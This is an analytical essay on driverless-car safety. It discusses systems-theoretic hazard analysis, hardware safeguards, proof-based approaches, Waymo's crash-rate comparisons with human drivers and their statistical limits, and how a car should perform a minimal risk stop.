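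The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, struck an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

The commission mainly blamed the crew, who had continued a landing with too much tailwind and too little runway when they could still have climbed away. It named the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. A rough calculation suggests that the delay in braking mattered considerably. The aircraft slowed at an average of 2.1 metres per second squared and would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. If it had slowed at that rate from the first touch, it would have stopped in about 1,820 of the 2,030 metres available. This estimate assumes more braking than was possible, because the brakes could not have worked fully with one leg barely loaded. The commission asked Airbus to study whether crews could use spoilers and reversers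 in an emergency regardless of the lock.

Airbus had foreseen deployment in flight, and the lock prevented it. The designers had not allowed for an aircraft that had landed but did not meet their criteria for being on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem on a Tupolev airliner in Moscow in 2012. After a soft landing in a crosswind, its weight switches did not operate and its reversers stayed shut. The pilots increased engine power to brake harder, which instead drove the aircraft forwards and eventually into a highway embankment.

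### Accidents in which every part works

No part of the Lufthansa aircraft had broken before it hit the embankment. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the handbook and the Therac-25 investigation, set out a theory of such accidents in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and returns to it in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026). She argues that older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, so engineers try to make each part more reliable or to stop one failure from causing the next. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control.

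In STAMP, designers state constraints on the behaviour of the whole system, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Controllers, which may be people or programs, enforce these constraints. Each controller relies on a process model, which represents the current state of the thing it controls and is updated from feedback. An accident can happen when this model is wrong, even if every part meets its specification. At Warsaw, the model in the aircraft's computers wrongly showed the aircraft as still in the air.

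Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor by warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The two reacted and gave off gas. Liquid in a separate vessel then rose too high, so an automatic protection system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded even though the valves and the protection system had worked as designed.

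Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a safeguard that caused an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra precaution broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe, and prefer to remove the hazard itself.

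Like Hansson, they observe that nobody has to predict every cause of sinking before fitting lifeboats. Leveson therefore accepts half of the hardware argument, that a safeguard can deal with causes its designers never imagined, but she wants engineers to ask what the safeguard itself will do in situations they did not have in mind.

### Hazard analysis of a left turn

Leveson's method for asking that question is called STPA ("System-Theoretic Process Analysis"). A left turn across oncoming traffic shows how it works.

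Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, here deaths and injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes STPA's definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. One such state is a car standing in the path of a vehicle that cannot stop in time. The matching constraint is that the car must not enter or remain in the oncoming lane when an oncoming vehicle is too close to stop in time.

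The analysts then draw the control structure, in which the driving software sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor and receives feedback from the sensors. An independent emergency brake is a second controller that acts on the same wheels but uses its own model of the road.

In the third step, they ask how each command could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways: a controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give one too early or too late, or apply one for too short or too long a time. The table applies these four ways to braking during the turn.

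| Braking command | Example of the danger |
|---|---|
| Not given | The car hits a pedestrian crossing the side street |
| Given when unsafe | The car stops across the oncoming lane |
| Given too late | The car brakes for an approaching vehicle after entering its path |
| Held too long | The car stays in the oncoming lane after the pedestrian has gone |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that would produce each danger. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two broad categories. In one, the controller issues an unsafe command. In the other, the command is safe but the machine does not carry it out properly, perhaps because the road is icy.

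A crash in June 2022 fits the table's second row. A Cruise taxi began a left turn along a workable path, then braked hard and stopped in the middle of the junction. According to Cummings's article, the software had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was travelling too fast to do so. The Prius went straight on and hit the taxi, and people in both vehicles were injured. An emergency brake would not have prevented the crash, because the taxi's mistake was to brake. An analyst who had filled in the table would at least have asked what should happen if either controller brakes halfway through a turn.

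*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports a more complete analysis of fully automated highway driving, which identified 27 unsafe control actions. In one, the driving computer fails to supply a valid path while the car is going too fast. This could happen if the car has lost communication with its operator's servers and is receiving wrong signals.

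According to the handbook, STPA can find "unknown unknowns" early in development, and it can identify causes that a search for broken parts would miss. But *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on automated driving, points out that the method essentially produces an analysis of the causes of given hazards. The results therefore depend on which hazards the analysts specify and how abstractly they word them. The hazard "The autopilot performs an unsafe manoeuvre" covers nearly everything, but the analysts still have to work out in STPA's third step which manoeuvres are unsafe.

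Experts can also produce a long list of hazards that is still incomplete. Leveson describes a trial at a fertiliser plant in which an experienced team used HAZOP, an older method that works through possible deviations from normal operation. The team generated 436 actions but missed a valve cut-off that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson uses the case to argue for STPA, but it is also a reason to doubt that any method will produce a complete list.

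### The driver nobody listed

The driver of an ordinary car provides some safeguards that don't appear in its design drawings. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) explains how this can mislead the makers of driverless cars. Its first author, Philip Koopman, is a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

Koopman and his colleagues discuss cars whose brakes, headlights and other parts already have safety ratings that assume a competent driver, as in Schildbach's power-steering example. A company that adds automation to the finished car has to replace what the driver was assumed to do, often without access to the analysis that defined it.

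Some of the driver's tasks are easy to overlook. If the brakes lose power assistance, a driver presses the pedal much harder. Drivers also hold a car straight after a tyre bursts, pump the brakes when the anti-lock system fails on a slippery road, and steer to the verge in the dark when the headlights go out. The automated system must do all this too, or the company must show that it doesn't need to.

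Koopman and colleagues recommend that the company reanalyse the base vehicle's faults and treat any defect reported in comparable cars as possible. One such defect is a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's direction of travel. Both steps are sensible, but the second works only for defects that have already occurred somewhere. The 2017 highway study cautiously rated every hazardous event as difficult or impossible to control. This removes the false assumption from the new system's ratings but does not show what the makers of the older parts had left for the driver to handle.

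### Failures that are hard to predict

Cummings makes a similar criticism of the driving software. She argues that its neural networks guess much as a language model guesses the next word, so their failures are hard to predict. The same car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun has moved.

Cummings's example of an unanticipated failure is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason. In May 2022, NHTSA told Tesla that it had received 758 complaints about this in two of its models. Those complaints involved driver-assistance cars, and Cummings's driverless cases date from 2021 to 2023, so both are weak evidence of how often current driverless taxis fail, but her argument about why failures are hard to predict does not depend on the rate.

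The unpredictability of software does not settle the dispute about hardware, because it is the reason people give for wanting independent safeguards. Cummings has a stronger argument about judgement. A person who comes upon fire engines and hoses knows to keep out, even if they have never seen that street in that state. She thinks neural networks lack this ability when the world does not match their training data, and a simple checker does not supply it.

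She also warns that a model can go out of date, for instance when a fleet moves to a city with different buses. A safeguard's specification can go out of date too. Moerdijk's engineers had good evidence that their catalyst was harmless, but that evidence no longer applied once the catalyst changed.

### What a proof covers

David Manheim favours proving that a car will stay within safe limits, but he is careful about what such proofs achieve, even though they may seem to make a list of hazards unnecessary. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* he builds the case in layers. The bottom layer is a small operating-system core that programmers can prove free of certain errors. Ordinary reliability engineering then gives failure rates for the sensors. The top layer combines rules of safe driving, for which he uses Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with a proven checker that holds the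 neural network to them.

Manheim says this keeps the network within safe limits but does not make it a good driver. He also accepts that every proof about a physical machine depends on a model of the world. Engineers prove that the car will not crash in a given situation if Newton's laws hold, but they do not prove the laws themselves.

His own essay shows how hard it is to state the conditions. His central claim was originally that if other cars obeyed the rules, the protected cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. He later added the conditions that no pedestrian jumps out anywhere but at a crossing or does anything else the car cannot dodge, that nobody commits other illegal acts, and that there are no acts of God such as lightning or meteors. He also changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents. These corrections are reasonable, but checking the proof would not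 have produced them, because a proof assumes its conditions.

Manheim would reply that nobody expects a human driver to dodge meteors either. He claims only that proofs work for clearly defined problems, such as avoiding blame for collisions. Much then depends on the definition. He classes a trick that makes a car pull over needlessly as a nuisance, not a safety issue, which is fair on an empty road but less so if the car blocks a fire station's exit.

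### Are the hazards few enough to list?

The best reply to the critics is that a car is a much simpler hazard than a chemical plant, where chemicals can react in ways the designers didn't foresee. Nearly all serious harm on the road comes from the energy of a collision. The car hits a person or a hard object, is hit by another vehicle, or leaves the road. The causes may be endless, but this list has hardly changed since cars were invented. Designers who limit speed and keep distances long can therefore cover most of the danger without foreseeing particular causes, such as an encounter with an articulated bus.

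This reply also deals with part of the Warsaw example. The Airbus lock blocked braking, so when it was wrongly engaged, the aircraft kept too much energy. Engineers can avoid that mistake in a car by choosing safeguards that only remove energy. These safeguards would not prevent every collision, because another vehicle can still hit a stopped car, as the Prius hit the stationary taxi.

Hardware safeguards have more trouble preventing harms that the car causes without hitting anything. A driverless taxi that stops in front of an ambulance has no kinetic energy and satisfies every limit on speed and distance. The delay may harm a patient several streets away, and no sensor on the car measures that harm. Stricter limits would only make the car stop more often.

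Passengers can come to harm inside a stationary car, for instance if it stops in thick smoke and they cannot open the doors. Suppose an interlock keeps the doors shut while the wheels are turning, so that nobody falls out. If a damaged sensor keeps signalling movement after the car has stopped, the interlock traps the passengers inside. A mechanical release that works without power would be a cheap solution, but someone has to foresee the need for it.

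Floodwater is similar. A car can roll gently into a flooded underpass without hitting anything, and its passengers can drown. Engineers could fit a sensor that stops the car when water reaches a certain height on the wheels, whether the driving software had missed the water or misjudged its depth. Independent hardware like this can guard against a hazard even when nobody foresaw the cause, but engineers would fit it only after someone had listed flooding as a hazard.

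When a car unlawfully passes a school bus, the danger is an ordinary collision with a child, so the example supports the critics less than it first appears to. The violation is still hard for a safeguard to catch, because a car can pass slowly, hit nobody and break no physical limit. A checker with a rule about hidden pedestrians would slow the car beside the bus, but the law requires it to stop, since nobody can tell when a child will run out. To enforce that law, a safeguard would have to recognise the flashing lights and the stop arm, which is much harder than measuring a wheel's speed.

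The collision-energy reply therefore holds for the most common way of dying on the road, but the critics are right about the others. It is difficult to tell from existing figures how many deaths those others account for. Official counts of road deaths cover people who die in crashes, so they leave out a patient who dies in a delayed ambulance. The counts also come almost entirely from roads full of human drivers, who move out of an ambulance's way so routinely that the designers of ordinary cars never had to list blocking one as a hazard.

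## The case for judging driverless cars by their road record

Human drivers also fail in ways that nobody lists in advance. A driver may faint, swat at a wasp or misread a junction that thousands of others have read correctly. Licensing authorities set a short test, let people drive and count the crashes, without asking learners to foresee such failures. Some people think driverless cars should be judged the same way, by how much harm they do per mile compared with human drivers on similar roads, rather than by whether engineers covered every failure beforehand.

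Crash counts are useful in a dispute about unforeseen failures because they include an injured pedestrian whether or not anyone foresaw the cause, while engineers have to design a safeguard with some harm in mind. Comparing driverless cars with human drivers also takes into account the harm done by waiting. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, so if driverless cars would do less harm than human drivers, more people die while the cars are being perfected. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this standard "positive risk balance". They cite a report that popularised the idea of deploying the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers.

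### Waymo's figures

Supporters of this view usually point to Waymo. Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

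| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Newspapers often repeat the first two percentages, as El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) did in October. The figures include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

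Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark predicts, or about 3 instead of 58. With so few crashes, chance could easily have made the count 1 or 6. Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals for its crash rates with the exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare events. For three crashes, this method gives a long-run average of between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 per cent. For injury crashes of all kinds, where Waymo had about 180 and the benchmark predicts about 1,020, the same calculation gives a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent. Luck alone cannot explain these differences, and the larger uncertainty is whether the human benchmark is fair.

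### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's record measures how often its own cars crash. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. US police reports for 2022 gave 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo with the lower number would make its cars look much worse than they are.

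NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

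A further adjustment gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. The results for individual cities depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is therefore 90 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65 per cent lower in Los Angeles. The difference between these reductions is mostly due to how people drive in the two cities, or how well the benchmark measures it.

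Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. It also compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers, which is the right comparison for estimating how the taxis affect the number of crashes. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but Waymo points out that nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive.

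Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. If a Waymo taxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it swerve into each other without touching the taxi, the collision does not count. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury. When it cannot get the report in time, it lists the severity as unknown.

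Hubbard's figures also showed that the cars drive nearly half their California miles with no rider aboard, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved and that its airbags deploy even in an empty car. Crashes that set off an airbag have fallen as much as crashes that injure someone, so empty seats cannot explain most of the improvement.

### Independent checks

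The most thorough outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body. It compared the crash reports that federal rules require from operators with state records of crashes by human drivers. According to Auto Service World, the study covered nearly 50 million driverless Waymo miles and more than 220 billion miles driven by people. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

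The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The results varied more by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a crash rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Of the 736 crash reports the researchers examined, only 64 described police-reportable crashes while the car was driving itself, so each city's result depends on a small number of crashes.

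Even an independent analysis of company reports depends on those reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) itself considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

Insurance claims provide another check, and they help with a problem Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. A company might fit its cars with good automatic emergency braking but add driving software that is worse than a person. The cars could still have a better safety record than the average human driver, whose car is older and lacks such braking, so the braking would hide the software's weakness. A fair test would therefore compare driverless cars with people driving similarly equipped ones.

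Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars as a whole, and 90 per cent fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance. For property damage claims, the reductions were 88 and 86 per cent. Modern driver assistance in ordinary cars therefore closes little of the gap, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of Waymo's driving software from that of its additional safeguards.

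Other operators' records are harder to assess. Tesla and Zoox also claim to be safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times, but none of these results test that claim. Federal rules require them to report crashes too, but to calculate a comparable rate, researchers also need to know how far the cars drove and where they crashed. Koopman and Widen complained in 2024 that the published federal reports left out crash locations and other details because manufacturers considered them confidential. Waymo publishes its mileage by area and the dates and locations of its crashes.

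One driverless system's results cannot show how safe another is. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested.

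### How many miles are enough to compare deaths?

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, calculates how many miles such a comparison would take.

American drivers at that time killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless car is exactly that dangerous. Its chance of causing a death in any one mile is 0.0000000109, so its chance of completing the mile without a death is *R* = 0.9999999891. Its chance of completing *n* miles without a death is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. When that chance has fallen to 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising for a car no safer than the human average. Statisticians would then say with 95 per cent confidence that the car is safer. Setting *R*ⁿ equal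 to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them into service. But El Español reports that Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so its total will have passed 275 million in early July 2026.

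The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. Each death raises the distance required, because a car no better than average becomes more likely to produce the same record. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for records that include deaths, which adds up the chances of seeing that many deaths or fewer. For the same 95 per cent confidence, it gives the following distances.

| Deaths observed | Miles needed |
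|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Any fatal Waymo crashes are among the company's three or so serious ones. If each of those had killed one person, Waymo would need about two more years at its present pace to show that its cars are safer than the 2013 average for human drivers. Deaths that were another driver's fault must also count, because the human average includes them.

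The human death rate also changes over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Koopman and Widen give a later figure of one death per 74 million miles, or 1.35 per 100 million. At that rate, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death would drop to 222 million miles. All these rates include freeways, country roads and motorcycles, so none is a good comparison for a city taxi.

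Showing that a driverless car is somewhat safer than human drivers takes far longer than showing that it is no worse. If driverless cars had a death rate 20 per cent below the 2013 rate for human drivers, researchers would need about 11 billion miles of driving for a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take Waymo 55 years at its present pace. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so detecting the same improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles. The road record can therefore support strong conclusions about injuries already, but only weak ones about deaths.

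Software updates also complicate the calculation, which assumes that the risk is the same in every mile. Waymo has changed its software many times and adds the miles of all versions together. If only the current version's miles counted, it would have to drive for about 16 months without a death or an update to reach 275 million miles. Waymo replies that car safety research often combines data in this way, as when studies of automatic emergency braking pool the systems of several manufacturers. Recent miles also make up most of its total. Combining the miles is reasonable if each update makes the cars safer or changes little, but nobody can tell from the combined record whether the latest update made them less safe.

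### The collision in Santa Monica

A low crash rate also doesn't show whether a car drove well in a particular case. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account on its page *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

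The taxi had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and was driving north at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, although a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the large Chevrolet ahead. The taxi braked but struck her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the side of the road. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and NHTSA has opened its own inquiry.

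Waymo has claimed that a human driver would have done worse. The NTSB account includes neither that comparison nor the speed of the impact. Waymo's studies of how well its cars avoid collisions often compare them with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard. Such a model can estimate whether a person would have braked as quickly, but it is less useful for judging whether a person would have been driving at 17 miles per hour beside a queue of parents dropping off children.

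Stopping distance depends a lot on speed. With half a second to respond and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 7.4 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour, but only 3.5 metres from 10. Some human drivers would have slowed down because of the school, and others would have been going at 25. With crash rates, we don't have to guess how fast people would drive, because the rates reflect the speeds they actually choose as well as their reactions. Waymo had 7 pedestrian injury crashes up to June, compared with the 93 predicted from the benchmark. But that figure covers pedestrians of all ages on all streets, so it would look much the same if the cars were unusually dangerous outside schools.

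### What a good average leaves out

Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. They propose six criteria for acceptable safety:

- The cars do less harm than human drivers in similar conditions and similarly equipped vehicles.
- They do not shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
- They almost never drive in a way that would be negligent in a person, and they are good at avoiding other people's mistakes.
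- Their makers follow the industry's safety standards, such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.
- No single behaviour poses an unreasonable risk, whatever the overall average.
- Their makers deal with questions of ethics and fairness, including openness and who is accountable for a crash.

Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, at least for injuries, but how much safer a car should be is a separate question. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that human drivers are a poor standard. Koopman and Widen cite research suggesting that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. By Waymo's figures, its cars are between five and six times as safe for injury crashes and about nineteen times as safe for serious ones.

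A fleet can lower the average risk and still fail the criterion on shifting risk. Koopman and Widen imagine one that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Supporters of the road record can answer by breaking down the figures by type of road user. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have fallen by 93, 86 and 82 per cent, so car passengers are not benefiting at the expense of everyone else. But police data and mileage figures do not separate out groups such as road workers or schoolchildren, and a dangerous pattern affecting one of these groups could involve only two or three crashes.

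The mix of crashes has also changed. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes in the human benchmark, but nearly half of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that when the rate for one type of crash falls by more than the total rate, that type becomes a smaller share. Waymo's injury crashes at junctions fell from an expected 404 to 15, while rear-end crashes fell only from an expected 169 to 88. In the IIHS study, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars only 40 per cent less often.

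Koopman and Widen warn that a company could excuse rear-end crashes because the law usually blames the driver behind, even when the front car braked for no visible reason. They want companies to show improvement both in the crashes they cause and in all crashes. Waymo's figures meet the second requirement because they count crashes regardless of fault. The rate of rear-end crashes has also fallen, even though they make up a larger share of the total.

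Crash databases do not record delayed ambulances, and Koopman and Widen leave open how far measures of safety should include disruption of emergency services. Supporters of judging cars by their road record could agree to count blocked ambulances per million miles as well. But a road record, like a safeguard, can deal with unforeseen causes and still miss an unforeseen hazard until people start to look for it.

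Courts and regulators also judge specific failures rather than averages. Koopman and Widen note that a driver with a perfect forty-year record is still guilty if he runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. NHTSA usually acts against a particular dangerous feature without weighing it against lives saved elsewhere. California applied the same logic when it banned Waymo from freeways over construction-zone incidents that had injured nobody. Someone who cares only about total harm could object that restricting a safer car may send passengers back to more dangerous human drivers. That is a good argument against withdrawing the whole service over one fault, but a weak one against making the company fix it.

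### One driver in every car

Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but every car running the same software may misread a new road sign on the same day. Koopman and Widen give the examples of a power cut that darkens traffic lights, an overloaded mobile network and a defective update, any of which could affect hundreds of cars at once. Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats each mile as a separate trial, so it does not allow for failures that happen together.

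Waymo's record so far amounts to about 55 serious crashes avoided over 271 million miles. A defective update would cancel out that benefit if it led one in 73 of the fleet's roughly 4,000 cars into a serious crash before the company could withdraw it. Nothing in the record suggests that this is likely, but the record is not much evidence against an event that might happen once in ten years.

When cars share software, a company can correct a mistake in all of them within days, while each new human driver has to learn from scratch. Over many years, this benefit may well outweigh the danger of many cars failing in the same way. But the company can correct a mistake only after someone has noticed it, and a severe flaw could injure many people before then.

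### Roads the record does not cover

A crash rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five American cities with little snow, so it gives no rate for freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar point about the cars' reliance on roads mapped in advance. Both driverless and human crash rates change with the type of road. Koopman and Widen note that human drivers in Pennsylvania are about five times as likely to die per mile on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the state's toll motorway.

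Supporters can point out that Waymo has expanded several times, and that its injury rate is below the human benchmark in all five cities. In Austin, where the IIHS found no improvement in its small early sample, Waymo now reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles. This gives some reason to expect good results in the next similar city. It gives much less reason to expect them in Toronto, where Waymo plans to operate in 2028, according to El Español, and where its cars will have to drive through Canadian winters.

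Driverless cars can build a road record in a new place or with new software only once they are carrying passengers under those conditions. Waymo therefore uses a safety case, rather than its crash rate, to decide whether a release is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by tests and other evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains. Waymo later uses the road record to check whether that judgement was right.

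## Whether stopping makes a driverless car safe

Apart from speed caps, the safeguards described so far mostly work by stopping the car, so they protect people only where a stationary car is safe for its passengers and everyone around it. Unlike a lift, which stops inside its own shaft, a car may stop in the path of other vehicles.

### From trigger to recovery

Engineers call the drive to a minimal risk condition a minimal risk manoeuvre. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list nearly 30 reasons for starting one. Some are failures within the car's operating limits, such as a crash, a dead power supply, a lost radio link or sudden ice. Others arise when the car reaches those limits. The rest are events that the designers did not consider, including combinations that nobody had imagined.

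An automatic stop, like a lift brake, can cover such events without diagnosing them. The car only needs to detect that its two computers disagree, or that its sensors give readings that cannot all be true.

The car then needs somewhere to stop. Stopping in its lane is quickest and needs the least equipment, only working brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane. Reaching the shoulder gets the car out of traffic, but it has to move sideways and detect whether the space is free. A car park or side street is even better for other drivers, but the car must drive for longer to get there. Kröger and Brettin note that people do not usually consider a stop in a motorway lane safe, and that the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. In a city, traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stationary cars ahead.

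The choice also depends on how much of the car still works. In filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, Cruise (2024) describes five "degraded states" that its taxis used.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, with tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
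| 3 | A malfunction that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions before stopping |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The most badly damaged car therefore stops where it most endangers other traffic, and it is also the least able to reduce that danger. It may still be safer there than if it kept moving.

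Zheng and colleagues review methods for stopping a car with damaged equipment. If the power steering fails, a program can plan a path that needs only weak steering. One team tested a "Blind Safe Stop", which uses only the wheel speeds and the steering angle, for a power failure that removes all outside positioning. If sensors no longer cover part of the road, the planner can put imaginary obstacles there and avoid them. Most of these methods depend on the car detecting the fault promptly and correctly, but a sensor may drift out of adjustment so slowly that there is no clear moment of failure.

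Once the car has stopped, somebody must decide whether it should stay there, rejoin traffic or move to a better place. Kröger and Brettin warn that moving a car out of a bad position can make the situation worse. The remote operator's connection may drop halfway, the damaged car may swerve into the next lane, and drivers used to seeing it stationary may not expect it to move.

They worked through five of the triggers with up to eight experts in two brainstorming sessions. In most cases the car could reach its stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design. Sometimes the operator had to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. The exercise was too small to show how often such cases occur.

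### A stop in mathematical terms

The supervisors described earlier keep a car within a set of safe states while it continues its trip. Zheng and colleagues define a minimal risk manoeuvre differently, because the car has to reach a particular kind of state and remain there. Let *S* be the set of states in which the car breaks no safety constraint, and let *M* be a smaller set within it, made up of safe stopped states. If *x*(*k*) is the car's state at time step *k*, a valid fail-safe method must guarantee that some finite number *K* exists for which:

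x(k) is in S for every k from 0 to K, and x(k) is in M for every k from K onwards

The car must stay safe on the way to a stop, stop within a limited time, and then remain safe. What counts as safe, both on the way and after stopping, depends on the circumstances. For example, a stopping place that suits a car with a flat battery may not suit one with smoke in the cabin.

Calculating every state from which a safe stop is possible usually takes too long to do while the car is moving. Newer methods check a single escape path instead. Whenever the planner proposes the next few seconds of driving, a program looks for a path from there to a safe stop. If it can verify one, the car follows the plan. Otherwise, the car follows the last verified escape path.

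The guarantee holds only if other road users behave as the program assumes, for instance by obeying traffic rules. Zheng and colleagues warn that the manoeuvre might provoke a collision if other road users behave differently. Suppose a car travelling at 14 metres per second (31 miles per hour) loses its connection and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, stopping in about 12 metres. A driver following 14 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. That driver needs 33 metres to stop but has only 26, and hits the car in front.

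If the first car brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead, the driver behind stops about five metres short of it. But the first car then needs more than 24 metres to stop, so it would hit a person standing 15 metres ahead. No single braking rate suits both cases, and a car that has lost its view of the road cannot determine which to use.

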